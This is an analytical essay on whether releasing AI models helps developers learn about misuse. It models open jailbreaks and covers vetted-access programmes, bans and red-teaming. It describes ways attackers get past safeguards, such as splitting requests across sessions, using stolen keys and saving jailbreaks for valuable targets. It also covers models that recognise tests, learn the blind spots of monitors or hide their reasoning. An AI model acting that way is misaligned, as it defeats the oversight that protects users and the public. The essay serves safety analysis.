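Releasing a model shows its developer how people try to misuse it, but it also lets attackers practise. OpenAI expects to learn more than attackers do. Under its policy of iterative deployment, it releases gradually more capable models and uses what it learns from each one to make the next safer. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI argues that AI is improving in steps rather than in one sudden jump, so lessons from current models should apply to later ones. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

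OpenAI contrasts this policy with its earlier caution over GPT-2, a language model that it initially withheld for fear of misuse. Miles Brundage, the company's former policy lead, disputes the contrast. According to Fortune (2025), he said OpenAI was already practising iterative deployment, because it released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each one. If he is right, a company can learn from release without giving a model to everyone at once.

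### Four premises

The argument for learning by release needs four things to be true:

1. The developer sees the attacks.
2. The attacks it sees resemble the ones that could do the most damage.
3. Repairs arrive before attackers do much harm.
4. No single failure is so costly that the lesson comes too late.

A developer sees only what happens on its own service, and attackers increasingly use several companies' models, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). In one case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. If the user had edited those reports elsewhere, OpenAI would have known only about the refusal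 and could have counted it as a success.

The second premise is weak because attacks change as models improve. OpenAI (2025) wrote in October that attackers were adding AI to "old playbooks" to work faster, without gaining new offensive abilities. Less than a year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that AI had directly carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations it described. The two companies see different attackers, so their reports aren't directly comparable. But even OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models useful rather than definitive.

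Repairs can also come too late to stop a fast attack. In one case that Anthropic investigated, criminals went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A classifier that the developer retrains the following week can protect only later victims. Attackers can automate their own repairs too. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, then rewrite the malware until the products no longer detected it.

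The fourth premise fails if one successful attack could cause a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lessons from each release prevent $50 million of harm, but each release also carries a one in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss from disaster is $100 million per release, so releasing is a mistake. Yet a company that released 20 models would have a 98% chance of avoiding disaster, and if it did, it would probably conclude that its policy was working.

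OpenAI accepts that some future models may be too dangerous to release widely, and says it might then limit them to trusted users or release only tools the AI has developed. The disagreement is therefore partly about when a model becomes that dangerous. OpenAI can reasonably argue that serious misuse takes many steps, which gives it several chances to notice, but this helps only if it sees some of those steps.

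There is good evidence that real use reveals failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some of its staff use a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that existing tests hadn't caught, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and restored limited access. OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. However, no outside attacker was trying to cause these failures, and OpenAI found them without a public release.

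Release is also a good way to learn about false positives, because people have good reason to complain when a safeguard blocks their harmless requests. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 with strict safeguards, which it plans to make less disruptive as it learns from use.

### How many jailbreaks are open at once?

A simple model helps show whether a developer should put more effort into finding jailbreaks or into fixing them quickly. If people discover λ jailbreaks a month, and each works for L months on average, then the average number open at any time is:

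N = λ × L

Queueing theorists call this Little's law. It also gives the average number of customers in a shop from how many arrive each hour and how long they stay.

As an invented example, suppose people find two jailbreaks a month. One finder reports theirs, and the developer fixes it in about three days (0.1 month). The other keeps quiet, and that jailbreak works for three months until an update happens to block it.

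| | Reported jailbreaks open | Hidden jailbreaks open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 3.1 |
| Repairs take half as long | 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 3.05 |
| Finders report 90% of jailbreaks | 1.8 × 0.1 = 0.18 | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | 0.78 |

Halving the repair time barely changes the average number of open jailbreaks (N), while hearing about more of them cuts it by three quarters. If discoveries come at random, the chance that no jailbreak is open at a given moment is e⁻ᴺ, which is 4.5% at the starting point, 4.7% with faster repairs and 46% with more reports. Even with more reports, somebody has a working jailbreak more than half the time.

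Detection matters so much here because a hidden jailbreak lasts 30 times as long as a reported one. The model also assumes that every open jailbreak does the same damage. That assumption would be wrong if finders reported jailbreaks by posting them online, where thousands of people could copy them.

Suppose a hidden jailbreak does one unit of damage each month and a posted one does k units. Halving the repair time then prevents 0.05k units of damage, while raising the reported share to 90% prevents 2.4 − 0.08k. Faster repairs prevent more damage when k is above about 18. When k is above 30, persuading more finders to post their jailbreaks does more harm than good. A developer that wants more reports should therefore make it easy to send them privately.

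The model also assumes that a repair blocks only the reported jailbreak and doesn't make the next one harder to find. If jailbreaks ran out as developers fixed them, as flaws slowly do in some software, λ would fall and each repair would have a lasting benefit. A repair might also block similar, unreported jailbreaks. If this halved the life of unreported jailbreaks to 1.5 months, the total would fall from 3.1 to 1.6. A repair that works on many variants could therefore be worth much more than one that arrives a day sooner.

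Because developers can measure how long their repairs take but can't count the jailbreaks they don't know about, they may be tempted to concentrate on repair speed even when the unknown jailbreaks matter more.

### Who ends up in the logs

The attackers a developer catches are not a random sample of those who use its models, and some are careless. OpenAI found workers at a Cambodian romance scam who gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. OpenAI (2025) linked a group of malware developers to Russian-speaking criminals because the developers had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), an attacker reportedly used the same email address to register a ChatGPT account and to send phishing messages.

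An invented example shows how much this could distort the record. Suppose 900 careless attackers and 100 capable ones use a model, and the developer catches half of the careless ones (450) but only 5% of the capable ones (five). Capable attackers make up 10% of the total but only about 1% of those caught. Because the developer has mostly removed careless attackers, whom it had least reason to fear, capable ones make up 17% of the 545 who remain.

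If the developer trains a safeguard on those 455 cases, most of the training examples will come from careless attackers. The safeguard may then catch 80% of that group instead of half, which will look like excellent progress even if it still misses nearly all capable attackers.

Capable attackers can also save a jailbreak for later. Each use risks exposing the method, so an attacker should use it now only if the immediate gain is greater than the expected loss. Suppose a jailbreak would be worth $1 million against a future target, and using it today has a 20% chance of leading to a fix. The attacker should wait unless today's target is worth more than $200,000. The developer would see no sign of the jailbreak until the attacker used it on the most valuable target, when a failure would do the most damage.

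Waiting is also risky for the attacker, because the next update may block the jailbreak by accident. If there is a 50% chance of that before the big opportunity comes, the threshold falls to $100,000. The old zero-day exploits that RAND studied lasted nearly seven years on average, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 less than three months apart. Frequent changes to models and safeguards may push attackers to use their jailbreaks sooner, where developers can see them. This is an inference, and it doesn't apply to open-weight models.

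Developers' monitoring does catch some capable attackers, not only amateurs. Anthropic says its evidence about the Russian espionage group was consistent with public reports linking it to the well-known hacking group Midnight Blizzard. Anthropic also stopped a group of Chinese-speaking operators whose AI agents searched for flaws in network equipment around the clock and produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month.

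But Anthropic caught the Russian group only after it had targeted more than 20 organisations and stolen over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. A threat report can be evidence that monitoring eventually catches attackers, even if it catches them too late to prevent serious harm.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) has the clearest figures on the attackers Anthropic has caught. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and scored each from 0 to 100 for risk. The share with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. More dangerous people may have started using Claude, or existing users may have become more ambitious. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed.

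The researchers chose these accounts because Anthropic knew enough about them to classify their techniques, so attackers who left few traces are probably underrepresented. Even within this group, the most dangerous were "not always the loudest". One espionage campaign from November 2025 received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 known attack techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. It stood out because the attackers built a system that let Claude carry out long parts of the attack with little supervision. A detector that counted techniques could easily have ranked the campaign below much less dangerous ones.

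Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. It found only one case of misuse of Claude Fable or Mythos, which was illicit distillation (training another model on a model's answers). This fits Anthropic's view that these models have much stronger safeguards. But Fable 5 was available for only about two months of that period, and attackers who evaded the safeguards may also have evaded the investigators.

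### Releasing to some people first

A developer can try to learn from use while giving attackers fewer chances by first releasing a model to a small group of vetted users. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that these users find one jailbreak every two months and report 90% of what they find. With the same repair times as before, only about 0.2 jailbreaks are open on average, compared with 3.1 after a public release. The developer receives 0.45 reports a month instead of one, so it learns about half as fast, with about a sixteenth as many jailbreaks open.

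This looks like a very good trade, but it depends on the second premise. Vetted users mostly want to do their jobs. They may reveal how the model fails during ordinary security work, but they have no reason to spend weeks disguising a criminal request. Staged access therefore also needs people hired to attack the model.

Daybreak, OpenAI's vetted-access programme for security work, has had two levels since August 2026. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the separate safeguards that screen ordinary users' hacking requests. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to find and exploit flaws and to refuse less often. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors their use and makes them promise to do only authorised work. From 1 September it also required individual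 users to have a hardware security key, a physical device that makes a stolen password much less useful.

Defenders who can't get into Daybreak Red get almost no help from OpenAI with advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of these requests, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol with its ordinary safeguards. Daybreak Blue raised Sol's rate only to 2.0%, because the model itself still refused nearly all of them.

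These requests are much more dangerous than everyday security work, so the 1.5% doesn't mean that ordinary users can't defend themselves. OpenAI recommends the Blue level for most defenders, for tasks such as reviewing code and responding to break-ins. But it admits that its ordinary safeguards can also block legitimate defensive work. SpecterOps, a security company with early access, said that in under a day GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished work that earlier models hadn't managed after weeks of occasional attempts. OpenAI chose to publish that endorsement, but if SpecterOps's experience is roughly typical, defenders without access to the model are at a serious disadvantage.

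Individuals as well as large companies can apply to Daybreak, but a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project may find it harder than a bank does to prove that their work is authorised. OpenAI is also restricting access in what it considers high-risk jurisdictions, which limits honest defenders there too. Attackers can avoid these checks by using weakly protected or open-weight models.

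Anthropic's Project Glasswing is narrower, since it is open only to selected partners. Restricting access this way makes most sense when the partners maintain software that millions of people use, because one patch protects many people who never had access. It helps much less with flaws in a hospital's own software, which no partner is likely to examine. Anthropic also has a Cyber Verification Program, which lets approved defenders use its models for tasks that could serve either attack or defence.

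Restricted models attract thieves. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says all of these attempts failed. But the criminal stole working access keys for several companies' models from one AI vendor, which shows that a restricted model's security depends on the security of the partners who can use it.

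Vetting can also admit the wrong people. Another criminal in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had also broken into and extorted. Someone like that could present a genuine record of responsible disclosure, so developers have to keep monitoring people after approving them.

### Bans and attacks after launch

Most threat reports end with the developer banning accounts. A ban is most useful against someone who needs the model for many steps, because it interrupts their work and makes them start again. Anthropic and OpenAI also share information about attackers with other companies, which can make it harder for a banned user to move elsewhere.

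However, accounts are a poor proxy for people. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a Russian group that was building software for attack drones, and eight had done only ordinary freelance work. A group in Yemen split its work on guided weapons across many sessions so that no single session would reveal what the work was for. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

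Stolen access makes bans even less precise. A French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using Claude only through other people's keys, and mixed the attacks with the owners' normal traffic. Disabling a stolen key stops the attacker from using it but also interrupts the owner's business. OpenAI lets companies that build on its models label each request with an identifier for the end user, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole company. That works when a company's customer misbehaves, but it may not help if a thief has the company's key and can choose the labels.

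OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" because some of the people it flags are doing valuable defensive work. OpenAI may ask these users to apply for trusted access instead of banning them. Banned attackers also learn that something gave them away, which can help them work out what to change. Investigators could learn more by watching for longer, but they would have to let some of the attack continue.

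Developers can learn about attacks without waiting for criminals to use them if they keep red-teaming after launch, as OpenAI says it does. If red-teamers in the model above find each hidden jailbreak at the same rate as updates happen to block it, its average life falls from 3 months to 1.5, and the number open falls from 3.1 to 1.6.

This benefit depends on red-teamers finding the same jailbreaks as attackers. In August OpenAI published details of GPT-Red, a model that improves its attacks by practising against other models. GPT-Red can make far more attempts than human testers. But OpenAI says it is currently strongest at prompt injection, so it may find fewer of the jailbreaks that matter for weapons or hacking.

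### If the model itself adapts

The model itself could also be the strategic party. If it can recognise a test and behave better during it, its behaviour before release will be a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards. The evidence in the GPT-5.6 system card is mixed. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may be less aware of tests, or its awareness may be harder to see. UK AISI found signs of awareness in 3.2% of one set of tests and 9% of another. Observing real use should help, since OpenAI found very little reasoning about grading or monitoring when it simulated the model's replies to real conversations. But release could also give a model more chances to find gaps in the monitoring, and OpenAI warns that a long-running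 model can learn the blind spots of a system that approves its actions. Vetting users and banning accounts would do little about this, because every copy of the model would have the same problem, so developers would have to rely more on monitoring the model itself. UK AISI found that monitors worked much better on GPT-5.6 Sol when they could read its reasoning than when they could see only its actions, so monitoring would become much weaker if future models learned to hide their reasoning.
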